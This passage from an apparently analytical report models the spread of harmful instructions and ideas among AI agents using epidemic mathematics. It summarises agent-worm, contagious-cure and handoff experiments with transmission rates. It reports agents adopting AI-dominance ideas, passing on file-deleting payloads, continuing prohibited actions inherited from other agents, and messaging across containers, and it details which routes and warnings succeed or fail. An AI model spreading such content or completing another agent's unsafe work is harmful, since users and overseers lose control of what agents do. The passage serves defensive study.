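These figures are for a single seed. With n independent seeds, the probability that all their chains die out is qⁿ. At R0 = 2 with exponentially distributed periods, the chains from five seeds all die out only about 3% of the time. Repeated introductions therefore make an outbreak almost certain when R0 is well above 1.

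Outbreaks that survive also tend to be larger than R0 alone suggests. At R0 = 2 the third generation has 8 carriers on average, but this average includes outbreaks that have already died out. Among the surviving outbreaks, the average is about 10 in the Poisson case and 15 with exponentially distributed periods. Researchers who study only behaviours that became popular on a platform are therefore likely to overestimate R0.

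Miller ran 500,000 simulated SIR outbreaks for each of several settings, in populations of 100 and 1,000. Outbreaks tended to be either small or large. Differences between carriers affected the chance of a large outbreak, but the share of the population it reached depended only on R0.

### Small populations and changing rates

In a very large population, the chance that one seed causes a large outbreak is practically zero up to R0 = 1 and rises above it. If infectious periods are exponentially distributed, the chance is 17% at R0 = 1.2 and 50% at R0 = 2. In a small team, the chance of a large outbreak is already substantial below R0 = 1 and rises gradually through it. Suppose one of ten agents starts with a habit, and agents that drop it become immune. The chance that at least half the team ever has the habit is 15% at R0 = 0.8, 22% at 1, 28% at 1.2 and 49% at 2.

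The change is gradual because an outbreak of five agents, which is ordinary below the threshold, is half of this team. Above the threshold, the team starts to run out of susceptible agents after only a few infections. Swailem and colleagues warn more generally that equations for averages become unreliable near extinction, where the numbers are small.

Even in large populations, the endemic level of infection rises gradually as R0 passes 1. In the SIS model it is only about 5% of the population at R0 = 1.05, and *Opinion Dynamics* notes that persistence becomes increasingly fragile as R0 falls towards 1. An estimate slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will last.

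The threshold also assumes constant rates. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) models infections whose recovery rate fluctuates randomly, and finds that they can grow exponentially even when R0 is below 1. This happens because periods of fast and slow recovery don't cancel out. Eight carriers become 64 if they double three times and one if they halve three times, so the two outcomes average 32.5. On an agent platform, recovery rates could fluctuate if operators clean up thoroughly in some weeks and hardly at all in others.

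### Why R0 does not give speed

The early growth rate is β − γ, which equals γ(R0 − 1), so it depends on how long infections last as well as on R0. A habit with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 per round and one with β = 0.02 and γ = 0.01 both have an R0 of 2, but the number of carriers doubles in about 1.4 rounds in the first case and 69 in the second. If a round is one half-hour heartbeat, those times are about 42 minutes and 35 hours. Dodds calls R0 deceptive because it combines too many features of the infection and the population's contacts in one number.

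### Bringing R0 below one

The formula R0 = mp/γ shows three ways to reduce R0. The fourth is to make some agents immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each carrier infects only (1 − v)R0 others on average. This falls below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R0

*Emergence* (2025) gives this share as the condition for herd immunity, in which the infection dies out even though some agents are still susceptible. *Optimal Control of Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) expresses the same threshold as a susceptible share of γ/β.

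Suppose each carrier contacts four agents per round, each contact has a 10% chance of passing on a habit, and infections last five rounds on average. Then R0 = 4 × 0.1/0.2 = 2. The table shows what each measure would have to achieve on its own.

| Quantity | At present | At the threshold | For R0 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission probability, p | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Contacts per round, m | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
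| Recovery rate per round, γ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Immune share, v | 0% | 50% | 60% |

A warning in the agents' instructions would lower R0 to 0.8 if it made them reject 60% of the attempts that now succeed. A platform could achieve the same reduction by showing each post to 60% fewer agents, and operators could do so by resetting agents often enough to shorten the average infection from five rounds to two. Making 60% of the agents fully immune would also lower R0 to 0.8. The effects of smaller measures multiply, so cutting both p and m by 30% is enough to bring R0 down to 0.98.

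Reducing contact lowers R0 only if recovery doesn't slow down with it. If agents forget old items only when new ones arrive, halving the number of messages halves both transmission and forgetting. The outbreak then takes twice as long, but R0 stays the same.

Faster recovery works only if it comes before the agent has passed the behaviour on. In the ten-agent example, each carrier sends two messages per round and half of them succeed, so R0 would still be 1 even if operators cleaned every carrier at the end of its first round.

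Partial immunity raises the share of agents that need protection. If R0 is 2 and a warning blocks 90% of attempts, at least 56% of agents need it, compared with 50% if it blocked every attempt. At R0 = 5, a warning that blocks 75% of attempts is not enough even if every agent has it. *AgentWorm* projected an R0 of 21 to 32, which would require complete immunity in 95% to 97% of agents.

Letting agents distribute the protection themselves is one way to reach high coverage quickly. *Agent-Native Immune System* proposes that agents generate and test "vaccines" and then share them with other agents.

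### Immunity in agents that share a model

The herd immunity formula assumes that susceptible agents are scattered among immune ones. This may be false if all agents run on one model, because they may nearly all resist an item or nearly all accept it, as in the chain experiments described earlier.

Suppose R0 is 2 when no agents are immune, and agents resist 60% of the items in a large test set. If each agent resists a different random selection, about 60% of agents are immune to any new item. Each carrier then infects 0.8 others on average, and outbreaks reach about five agents before stopping.

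If the agents are identical copies that resist the same items, the average share resistant to an item is still 60%, but either all the agents resist a given item or none do. Six items in ten cannot spread, while the other four enter a fully susceptible population in which R0 is 2. An SIR outbreak that takes off there reaches about 80% of the agents. If resistance to each item is independent, the chance that all the agents are susceptible to at least one of ten items is over 99%.

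Using two unrelated models in equal numbers reduces this risk. If each model accepts 40% of items independently, the whole population is susceptible to only 16% of items. When just one model accepts an item, half the agents are immune and each carrier infects one other on average, which is not enough for a large outbreak. The protection depends on the two halves mixing, because immune agents elsewhere do little to protect a group of same-model agents that talk mainly to one another.

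Agents' instructions also differ, so a real population is unlikely to be perfectly uniform. Before relying on an average immune share, an operator should check whether the same agents fail on the same items.

### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

*Agent Smith* left open how to design a practical defence. In *Cowpox*, Wu and colleagues responded with the contagious cure described earlier. A few guard agents inspect their own answers, and when a guard finds that an image caused harmful output, it replaces that image with the cure.

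The model has three groups of agents: susceptible (S), infected (I) and cured (C). As before, p is the chance that an infected questioner infects a susceptible answerer. The chance that a cured questioner passes the cure on is δ if the answerer is susceptible and ε if it is infected. An infected questioner can also reinfect a cured answerer, with probability η. Leaving out spontaneous recovery, the average changes per round are

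change in I = ½[pSI − (ε − η)CI]

change in C = ½[δSC + (ε − η)CI]

Wu and colleagues assume in their proof that agents do not forget and that δ equals ε. The cured share C then changes by ½C[ε(1 − C) − ηI]. The infected share I cannot exceed 1 − C, so if ε is larger than η and at least one agent has the cure, C grows until every agent has the cure and the infection is gone.

The equations also show that the cure does little to stop the initial outbreak. The infection grows while pS exceeds (ε − η)C, and C is zero until a guard has received the infectious image and responded. With p = 0.8, ε = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the infection starts to shrink only when cured agents outnumber susceptible ones by a third. *Cowpox* therefore provides a form of recovery that becomes faster as more agents carry the cure, rather than keeping the population below the threshold from the start.

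The experiments showed the same pattern. They used 128 agents, four of them guards, and four versions of the infectious image.

| Share of agents | Without guards | With four guards |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Ever infected by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

The cure removed nearly all infections by round 50, but most agents had been infected by then. This may be acceptable if the harm comes from long-lasting infections, but it is a poor result if one harmful action by each agent is enough to do the damage.

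Increasing the number of guards to 16 lowered the peak to about 40%, because a guard was likely to meet the image sooner. The guards' checks did not have to be very accurate, because guards usually had several opportunities to examine the image. The checker missed harmful output in 12.5% of test cases when it judged a single turn and in 3% when it judged three.

A fixed number of guards is much less useful in a larger population. If infections reach agents in random order, the first of four guards receives the image after about a fifth of the population has. That is roughly 26 agents out of 128 but 200,000 out of a million, and the cure only then starts to spread, from a single agent. In tests that kept four guards but raised the population to as many as 512 agents, the peak came later and was higher. Keeping the guards at 3% of the population would avoid much of this, since the first guard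 would receive the image after about 32 infections whatever the population size.

### Testing the assumptions behind the cure

The proof assumes that agents never forget, but the infection still almost disappeared in the main tests, where agents had albums of only ten images and remembered three exchanges. Forgetting did weaken the protection. With smaller albums, fewer agents were infected at the peak, but more became infected at some point, because agents lost the cure as well as the infectious image and could catch the infection again.

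An attacker who adapts makes it harder to guarantee that ε is larger than η. Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker who obtained the cure and used it to develop a new infectious image, released in round 65. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first, so the old cure gave some protection. They also argue that a defender always has the easier task, because a cure only has to be chosen, while an infectious image must also produce the harmful output. Even if this is true, the defender needs time to respond to each new image, and agents become infected in the meantime.

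Most of the tests used one model for all agents, which Wu and colleagues consider the hardest case for the defender. When each agent was randomly assigned one of two models and one of two image-retrieval systems, the infection spread less well and the cure worked almost as well as before. This fits the argument for mixing models, but all these tests used the same kind of pairwise chat, and they acknowledge that results may differ in other settings.

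*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, which proposes a rival defence, retested *Cowpox* with four infected agents among 128 at the start. On LLaVA-1.5, the model used in the original study, 95% of agents were infected at some point in one representative test, although no more than 41% were infected at once. The cure was less effective on Qwen2-VL, where infections peaked at 83% of agents and 67% were still infected in round 24. The paper also reports weak results for two other models, but their infection figures are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

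The rival defence runs on every agent. Before each conversation, an agent simulates several possible exchanges and checks whether they all lead to the same image and similar answers. If they do, it searches its album for the suspicious image and deletes it. This lets agents recover before they infect others, which keeps the infection below the threshold from the start. In the main tests with four seeds, at most seven agents were infected, and in most of these tests the seeds were no longer infected by the time of the first conversation.

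The checks roughly doubled the running time, and in a separate test the clean-up removed about 19% of the harmless images along with nearly 98% of the infectious ones. The defence also requires access to every agent's album, whereas *Cowpox* requires control of only a few agents. *Cowpox* may therefore be the only feasible choice of the two for a platform whose agents belong to thousands of different owners, even though it allows most agents to become infected first.

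## How often one agent passes a behaviour to the next

To estimate R0 for real agents, researchers need to measure the transmission probability p. They can do this by exposing agents that don't have the behaviour to one that does and counting how many pick it up. Three studies from 2026 did all or part of this, using different models, content and rules for counting an agent as infected.

### Teams of coding agents

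Papadopoulos and colleagues gave teams of six agents a shared software project and let each agent run for 30 turns. One agent, the seed, was given an idea and told to spread it, and could only send private messages. In one layout, the seed could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one teammate, which could message the rest, so the idea needed at least two steps to reach the other four.

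The ideas were concern for whales, the moral standing of AI systems, world dominance by a particular country, and AI dominance over humans. When the seed could reach everyone, AI dominance spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The idea about the moral standing of AI systems spread in all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents wrote nothing to memory. A harmless idea can therefore spread among copies of a model even when a harmful one does not.

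When the seed could write to only one teammate, few agents caught any idea, because ideas seldom spread past that teammate. This is partly because the experimenters had chosen the seed's instructions by testing many versions in the layout where it could write to all five teammates. That layout is a weak test of contagion. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the seed did much of the spreading itself, so a high infection rate there does not show that infected teammates would pass the idea on.

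### Chains of meetings

The chain experiments directly tested how often one agent passes a behaviour to the next. A carrier met a newcomer, and each had ten turns. Another model then read the newcomer's files to judge whether the newcomer had picked up the content and would probably pass it on. Infected newcomers became the carriers for the next hop.

The experimenters fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the current carriers, because the number of carriers would otherwise soon have become unmanageable. If two out of ten newcomers caught the content, those two each had five meetings in the next hop. The share of meetings that end in infection is an estimate of p for that hop.

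The main tests used four pieces of content containing instructions for agents, which ranged from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. All four spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and among copies of Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. It depended strongly on where the carrier had stored the content.

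| Carrier | Newcomer infected | Failed because of carrier | Failed because of newcomer | Infected when carrier did its part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| Later carrier, content in persona file | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Later carrier, content in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

The last column, calculated from the others, excludes meetings that failed because of the carrier. It shows that the content did not become less persuasive after the first hop. Later carriers infected fewer newcomers mainly because they did not always try. About 88% of later carriers had the content in the persona file, which puts their average p at about 50%.

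Giving agents coding tasks reduced spread, mostly because carriers focused on the work and forgot to pass the content on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made newcomers more suspicious.

Susceptibility varied widely among the other models. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI dominance in the coding teams, was about as susceptible to the action content as Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so with a blank persona. The seeds running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the content and warned the newcomer instead. These comparisons make the other models look somewhat more resistant than they may be, because the experimenters had selected the content for its success with Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tried selecting content specifically for Sonnet 4.6, but that failed too.

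### More than 1/p contacts

If a carrier meets c susceptible agents before it recovers, and each meeting passes on the behaviour with probability p, the carrier infects cp agents on average. The number of carriers grows if cp is greater than 1, so Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule that each carrier must meet more than 1/p agents. This is the same threshold as R0 = 1, with c = m/γ, where m is the rate at which a carrier meets susceptible agents and γ is the recovery rate.

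With the rates in the table, a seed needs more than 1.6 contacts, a later carrier with the content in its persona file needs more than 1.8, and one with the content in another file needs about six. Each contact must be with a different agent that is still susceptible, so ten messages to the same agent do not count as ten contacts.

Content can spread even when p is low, because files can keep it for a long time. An agent that meets one new agent a day and keeps the content for a month has c = 30, so p only has to exceed 3.3% for the content to spread. Posts on a public feed can also reach many readers at once.

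The rule assumes that p stays above zero from one hop to the next. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook and tried to spread content through posts. Some posts infected their first reader, but the content was so diluted in that reader's own posts that they never infected anyone else. No number of readers would have made it spread further. In a variant where a program rewrote the reader's persona file directly, a carrier's post infected the next reader about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4. At 5%, growth would need more than 20 susceptible readers per carrier, assuming the rate held on later hops, which the researchers did not test.

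They also searched some 700,000 real Moltbook posts and found about 2,000, by about 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start such a chain. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the related posts, and other agents stopped reposting soon after those accounts stopped posting. One campaign continued briefly after its main author stopped, but human owners may have kept it going.

### Content that changes between hops

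Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked how ideas drifted over up to ten hops. An infected agent went on to the next hop if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if this no longer resembled the original idea. The researchers measured the idea separately by asking infected agents questions designed to bring it out and having a model score the answers from 0 (absent) to 2 (clear).

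Among the versions from the coding teams, AI dominance and German dominance failed to infect even the first newcomer, and concern for whales lasted only a few hops. The other three ideas survived all ten hops, but with low scores that tended to fall further. The experimenters then selected new versions specifically for the chain. Some of these kept most of the idea for ten hops, while many others lost it but spread just as well.

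The idea changed for two main reasons. Agents often added it to their existing persona instead of replacing the persona, so it blended with instructions about being helpful. They also tended to make the idea more acceptable when they retold it. For example, a message about American dominance became a note about agents depending on the Linux machines they run on.

An idea can therefore die out while the outbreak it started keeps growing. Suppose each carrier meets three newcomers and infects each with probability p = 0.5, and 40% of transmissions lose the original idea. Each carrier then infects an average of 1.5 newcomers, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for growth, but passes on the original idea to an average of only 0.9, which is below it.

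### Selection along the chain

Each hop starts only from agents that the previous hop infected, which favours the versions that spread best, even if no version improves. Suppose half the carriers have a version with p = 0.6 and half have one with p = 0.3. The average infection rate at the first hop is then 45%. Two thirds of the new carriers have the better version, so the average rises to 50% at the second hop, 54% at the third and 57% at the fourth.

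The same thing would happen in a real outbreak, where the better version would also leave more carriers. Rates from late hops therefore estimate reasonably well how often late carriers pass the content on, but they overstate the rate for the average early carrier. They also come only from content that had done well in trial runs, so a steady rate over many hops is little help in estimating the chance that a new piece of content spreads at all.

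Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of selection by running the action content for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop and only the persona file carried over. All four pieces of content survived. Two accumulated changes, while the surviving copies of the other two were mostly identical to the original. They then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, and some versions of the two that had changed infected more newcomers than the originals did. This suggests selection, but an infection rate from 50 meetings has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the best of several versions will often beat the original by luck.

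Small samples can also leave only one infected newcomer at some hop. Every later carrier then descends from that agent and inherits whatever is unusual about its copy. The published error bars are conditional on the previous hop's result, so they understate the uncertainty about later hops, as the paper acknowledges.

### AgentWorm's rates over several hops

*AgentWorm* tested copies of OpenClaw running on five models. The harmful content reached the target agent through a web page, an installable add-on or a direct message. A trial succeeded if the target agent stored the content in its configuration, carried out the harmful action after a restart and then passed the content on in a new conversation. The attacking agent had up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. Across 450 trials per model, the success rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and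 Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

A separate experiment ran 30 chains per route, each for at most five hops.

| Route | Success rate per hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.86 | 4.1 hops |
| Add-on | 0.96 | 4.8 hops |
| Direct message | 0.74 | 3.0 hops |

Web pages and add-ons carry a fixed copy of the content, but each agent has to write direct messages itself. The paper attributes the shorter chains for direct messages to this rewriting, which made the content vaguer and less authoritative. It gives only one success rate per route, so readers cannot check how much the success rate fell with each hop.

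In chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas kept spreading even though agents rewrote them. This is compatible with the *AgentWorm* result because the two studies defined success differently. *AgentWorm* required specific instructions to survive and checked the configuration file for particular keywords, so a vaguer version counted as a failure. Papadopoulos and colleagues accepted any version that the agent was likely to pass on.

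The per-hop rates for web pages and add-ons are higher than the success rates for the same routes (0.66 and 0.91) in the main experiment with Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model. The per-hop rates are close to the rates at which agents passed the content on in that experiment (0.87 and 0.97), so a hop in the chains probably counted as successful even if the agent never carried out the harmful action.

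### How much a warning helps

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped all four pieces of action content. They then tried to get past it with more than 150 new versions, selected over 15 rounds using only Claude Haiku 4.5, but none spread beyond one hop. The few newcomers that carried out the action still refused to pass the content on. R0 is therefore zero from the second generation onwards, however many agents a carrier meets.

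Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*, which tested three increasingly strict sets of security instructions in 180 trials per set on four models.

| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| General caution | 0.55 |
| Treat outside content as data, never as instructions | 0.53 |
| Also refuse outside requests to change configuration files | 0.37 |

Even with the strictest instructions, a carrier with five contacts would infect almost two others per cycle.

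The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. None of the *AgentWorm* instructions mentioned content that contains a request to pass it on, the one feature shared by all the content in the Papadopoulos experiments. The models, routes and number of attempts also differed, and neither study tested the other's instructions. The near-total immunity in the chain experiments therefore applies to one kind of content and mainly to two models. A general instruction to be careful may not have the same effect.

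When *AgentWorm* confined the agents' tools to a temporary workspace, changes to configuration files disappeared at the end of the session and no trial succeeded. The study found the settings of 14 active deployments on GitHub, and none used this protection.

Restricting the commands that agents could run also reduced the success rate to zero, but only because the harmful action no longer worked. Agents still stored the content in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. In an epidemic model, these agents would be carriers without symptoms.

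### The projection to 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* used its success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each with five contacts per cycle. At a success rate of 0.84, one carrier infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle when all its contacts are susceptible. At 0.40, it infects 2. These numbers are transmission rates per cycle (β), although the paper's graphs label them R0. R0 is the number of others a carrier infects over the whole time it is infected. If operators clear 5% of infections per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so R0 is 4.2 × 20 = 84 at the higher success rate and 2 × 20 = 40 at the lower one.

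*AgentWorm*'s range of 21 to 32 for the threshold ratio comes from a conversion to continuous time. In a model with separate cycles, one carrier with β = 2 becomes three after one cycle. In a differential equation, new carriers start infecting others immediately, so a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, triples their number over one cycle. *AgentWorm* therefore replaces β with ln(1 + β) and the recovery rate γ with −ln(1 − γ).

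The converted rates match the early growth of the outbreak, but the paper also uses them to calculate the endemic level. At that level the number of carriers is no longer growing, so there is no longer a reason to lower β. The converted rates give an endemic level of about 95% for Kimi-K2.5, whereas the formula 1 − 1/R0 gives 97.5% with R0 = 40.

Repeated contacts might seem to explain the lower figure. When most agents are infected, a susceptible agent may receive several successful attempts in one cycle but can become infected only once. With five random contacts, its chance of infection in a cycle is 1 − (1 − pI)⁵. The endemic level is where new infections balance recoveries:

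(1 − I)[1 − (1 − pI)⁵] = γI

For p = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, this gives 94.8%, close to the paper's figure. But the paper's equation contains no such limit, and the two figures do not agree in the scenario where operators clear half of all infections per cycle.

| Endemic level | p = 0.84, 5% cleared | p = 0.40, 5% cleared | p = 0.84, 50% cleared | p = 0.40, 50% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/R0 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 88% | 75% |
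| *AgentWorm* | 97% | 95% | 58% | 37% |
| One infection per agent per cycle | 95.2% | 94.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Same, with new carriers also cleared | 95.0% | 94.5% | 48% | 34% |

The paper's range of 37% to 58% is lower than the 50% to 70% that comes from dividing its R0 by ten, because the conversion also raises the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.69.

The 95% comes from the conversion, not from saturation. The two calculations agree when recovery is slow because in both, a susceptible agent is infected again after about one cycle, so roughly 5% of agents are susceptible at any time. When recovery is fast, the endemic level depends heavily on timing. The last row of the table assumes that when operators clean up at the end of a cycle, they also reach agents infected during that cycle, before those agents have contacted anyone.

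The timing of clean-up can determine whether the infection survives. *AgentWorm* projects that the infection dies out with one contact per cycle, an average success rate of 0.63 and half of all infections cleared per cycle. But a carrier that infects 0.63 others per cycle and lasts two cycles infects 1.26 in total, which is above the threshold of one needed for the infection to persist. The infection dies out only if the clean-up removes many new carriers before they infect others.

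The inputs are uncertain too. The success rates allow three attempts per contact, and with one attempt they fall to 0.62 for Minimax-M2.5 and 0.22 for Kimi-K2.5. A trial also counts as a success only if the harmful action works, but the content can spread even when the action fails. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed the content on in 55% of trials, although only 40% counted as successes. An R0 of 84 also requires a steady supply of new contacts, since an agent that always talks to the same five others can infect only those five until some of them recover.

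Correcting the first two inputs still leaves R0 far above 1 if operators clear only 5% of infections per cycle. The conclusion that occasional clean-up would not end the outbreak is therefore more reliable than any of the projected percentages. But the paper did not measure the number of contacts or the recovery rate. It also does not give the length of a cycle, so the projection cannot be used to estimate how many days an outbreak would take.

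### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

Wu and colleagues measured an earlier step with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 simulated workplace tasks, such as handling a refund, releasing software or sharing medical information. Each task has a prohibited action and a safe alternative. Every model attempted each task once under each of three conditions: a legitimate request, a direct request for the prohibited action, or the record of an agent that had been about to take that action, with the instruction to continue. A protected log recorded what the model did.

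| Model | Legitimate request | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models took the prohibited action more often when they inherited it as unfinished work than when they were asked for it directly. For Qwen the difference was one task out of 20, so the evidence comes from the other three. The rates are imprecise because each model ran 20 tasks once each. GLM-5.3-Flash's 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

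The amount of unsafe work in the record mattered less than whether the record included a complete action. In further tests, the experimenters cut the record short at about a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. GLM-5.3-Flash took the prohibited action in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened record ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it ended partway through the reasoning or text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never took the action after a shortened record, but it did not complete any task safely either, because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved. A low rate of harm in this benchmark therefore does not always mean that a model resisted the unsafe behaviour, and it does not show that the model recovered.

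These experiments measure susceptibility, because each one ended with the first recipient, which had no other agent to pass the behaviour to. The experimenters produced the unsafe record with a modified model and placed it in the recipient's context, so no agent had to decide to contact another. The log also omitted agents that adopted the unsafe plan but failed to carry it out, so adoption may have been more common than the table shows.

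In the simplest version of their model, Wu and colleagues define R0 as the number of handoffs an infected agent makes multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. With an adoption rate of 55%, R0 would exceed 1 if each infected agent made two handoffs. But this assumes that the unsafe work a recipient hands on is as persuasive as the record it received. The chain experiments showed that this assumption can fail badly when recipients store the content outside the persona file. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading R0 from their results.

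They also checked whether supposedly separate agents can communicate. Using the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, they transferred three short test messages between two containers. Cutting off the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer. The test shows that a path exists, but because no language model took part, it doesn't show whether agents would find the path or how often they would use it.

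### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Each experiment counts a different event as infection and gives agents a different amount of exposure.

| Experiment | An agent is infected if | Exposure in one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Coding teams, Papadopoulos and colleagues | its memory file clearly advocates the idea | 30 turns in a team with a seed |
| Chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues | its files contain the content and would probably lead it to pass it on | one meeting of ten turns each |
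| *AgentWorm*, main experiment | it stored the content, carried out the action and passed the content on | up to three attempts of up to eight turns |
| RogueHandoff-20, Wu and colleagues | it carried out the prohibited action | one unfinished record and an instruction to continue |

The same agent could count as infected in one experiment and uninfected in another. An agent that retells a story about whales without adopting the cause transmits the idea, but the coding-team judge would score it only 1 out of 3. An agent that stores harmful content and forwards it without carrying out the action would count as infected in the chains but not in *AgentWorm*. An agent that carries out the action but never mentions it would count as infected only in RogueHandoff-20.

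In *AgentWorm*, Kimi-K2.5 has an infection rate of 40%, which is the share of agents that completed a full infection cycle within three attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash also has an infection rate of 40% in RogueHandoff-20, but there it is the share of tasks in which the model finished what another agent had started. Because the two rates measure different things, their average would not be a transmission probability.

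Adjusting for the number of attempts would not solve the problem, because repeated attempts are not independent. For Kimi-K2.5, a success rate of 22% on the first attempt would give 53% after three independent attempts, but the measured rate was 40%. For Nemotron-3-Super, 46% would give 84%, but the measured rate was 56%. Attempts probably fail almost every time for some combinations of model, route and content, so repeating them there adds few successes. A rate measured over three attempts therefore cannot be converted into the p of a single contact without the results of each attempt.

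## How the communication network changes spread

R0 depends on which agents can reach which, and on how often a contact passes the behaviour on. The models so far have assumed a well-mixed population, but many agent systems have fixed channels. For example, a coding agent may report to a single coordinator, and a reviewer may read the output of three writers. Two systems with the same number of agents and channels can have very different epidemic thresholds if the channels are arranged differently.

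### The spectral threshold

A network model treats each agent as a node and each channel between two agents as a link. The adjacency matrix, A, lists the links. Its entry a_ij is 1 if agent j can send to agent i, and 0 otherwise. An agent's degree is its number of links. The transmission rate per link, β_edge, is the rate at which an infected agent infects a susceptible one across a single link. If x_i is the probability that agent i is infected, the SIS model becomes

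dx_i/dt = β_edge(1 − x_i)·Σ_j a_ij x_j − γx_i

The sum is the expected number of infected agents that can send to agent i. Multiplying it by 1 − x_i, the chance that agent i is susceptible, assumes that the states of neighbouring agents are independent. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, calls this the individual-based mean-field approach. An exact model would have to track every combination of the agents' states, and 20 agents have more than a million combinations.

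Early in an outbreak every x_i is small, so 1 − x_i is close to 1 and the equations reduce to

dx/dt = (β_edge·A − γ)x

where x is the list of all the probabilities. In a connected network these probabilities soon settle into fixed proportions, with well-placed agents more likely to be infected than others. Multiplying the list by A then scales every entry by the same factor, which is the spectral radius ρ(A). The infection grows at the rate β_edge·ρ(A) − γ, so the threshold is

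β_edge/γ = 1/ρ(A)

and R0 = β_edge·ρ(A)/γ. If every agent has k links, ρ(A) = k. In a complete network of N agents, where each has a link to all the others, ρ(A) = N − 1. This gives the well-mixed threshold again, with β = β_edge(N − 1).

### A ring and a star

Suppose 101 agents form a ring, in which each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours. Another 101 form a star, in which one hub exchanges messages with 100 leaves, agents that have no other contacts.

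| | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 101 | 100 |
| Mean degree | 2 | 1.98 |
| Spectral radius ρ(A) | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold for β_edge/γ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R0 if β_edge/γ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

A short calculation confirms the 10. Suppose the hub is ten times as likely to be infected as each leaf, and write these relative probabilities as 10 for the hub and 1 for each leaf. The hub receives from 100 leaves, so multiplying by A changes its entry from 10 to 100. Each leaf receives only from the hub, so its entry changes from 1 to 10, which is the same tenfold increase.

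The R0 of 2 is an average over hubs and leaves, which infect very different numbers of others. With β_edge/γ = 0.2, an infected hub would infect 20 leaves if all its leaves were susceptible throughout, while an infected leaf would infect 0.2 hubs. The number of carriers is therefore multiplied by 20 × 0.2 = 4 over two generations, or by 2 per generation.

In a star, making the hub immune stops all transmission, because the leaves have no other contacts. If half the leaves are immune instead, the remaining star has 50 susceptible leaves and a spectral radius of √50, or about 7.1, so R0 is still 1.4. It takes 75 immune leaves to bring R0 down to 1, although the formula for a well-mixed population, 1 − 1/R0, gives an immunity threshold of only 50%.

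### Hubs in large networks

In many large networks, a few nodes have far more links than the rest. A network is scale-free if the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as a power of k, with an exponent between 2 and 3. (Most papers call this exponent γ, but this report uses γ for the recovery rate.) As such a network grows, its mean degree stays finite, but the mean of the squared degrees grows without limit.

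The squared degrees matter because hubs are both easy to infect and highly infectious. An agent with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an agent with one, and once infected it has 100 links along which to pass the behaviour on. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean squared degree, averaging over agents with the same degree gives the SIS threshold

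β_edge/γ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

Suppose 99% of agents have 4 links and 1% have 400, an average of about 8 links each. The threshold would be 0.126 if every agent had the average number of links, but with the 400-link hubs it is 0.005.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) reached this result in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* while trying to explain how computer viruses could persist for so long while infecting so few machines. They analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains survived for months, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for some types, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks. Yet they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In a standard SIS model, this would require every virus to have an R0 only just above 1.

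Their simulations of SIS on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million nodes showed no threshold. The infection persisted at any transmission rate if the network was large enough, though at low rates only a very small share of nodes was infected. For networks with an average of six links per node, their approximate formula for the endemic level is 2·exp(−γ/(3β_edge)), which gives about 7% infected at β_edge/γ = 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05. If every node had exactly six links, the threshold would be 0.17 and the infection would die out at both of these values. According to *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, by the same two physicists, networks whose degree distribution falls off exponentially do have an ordinary threshold.

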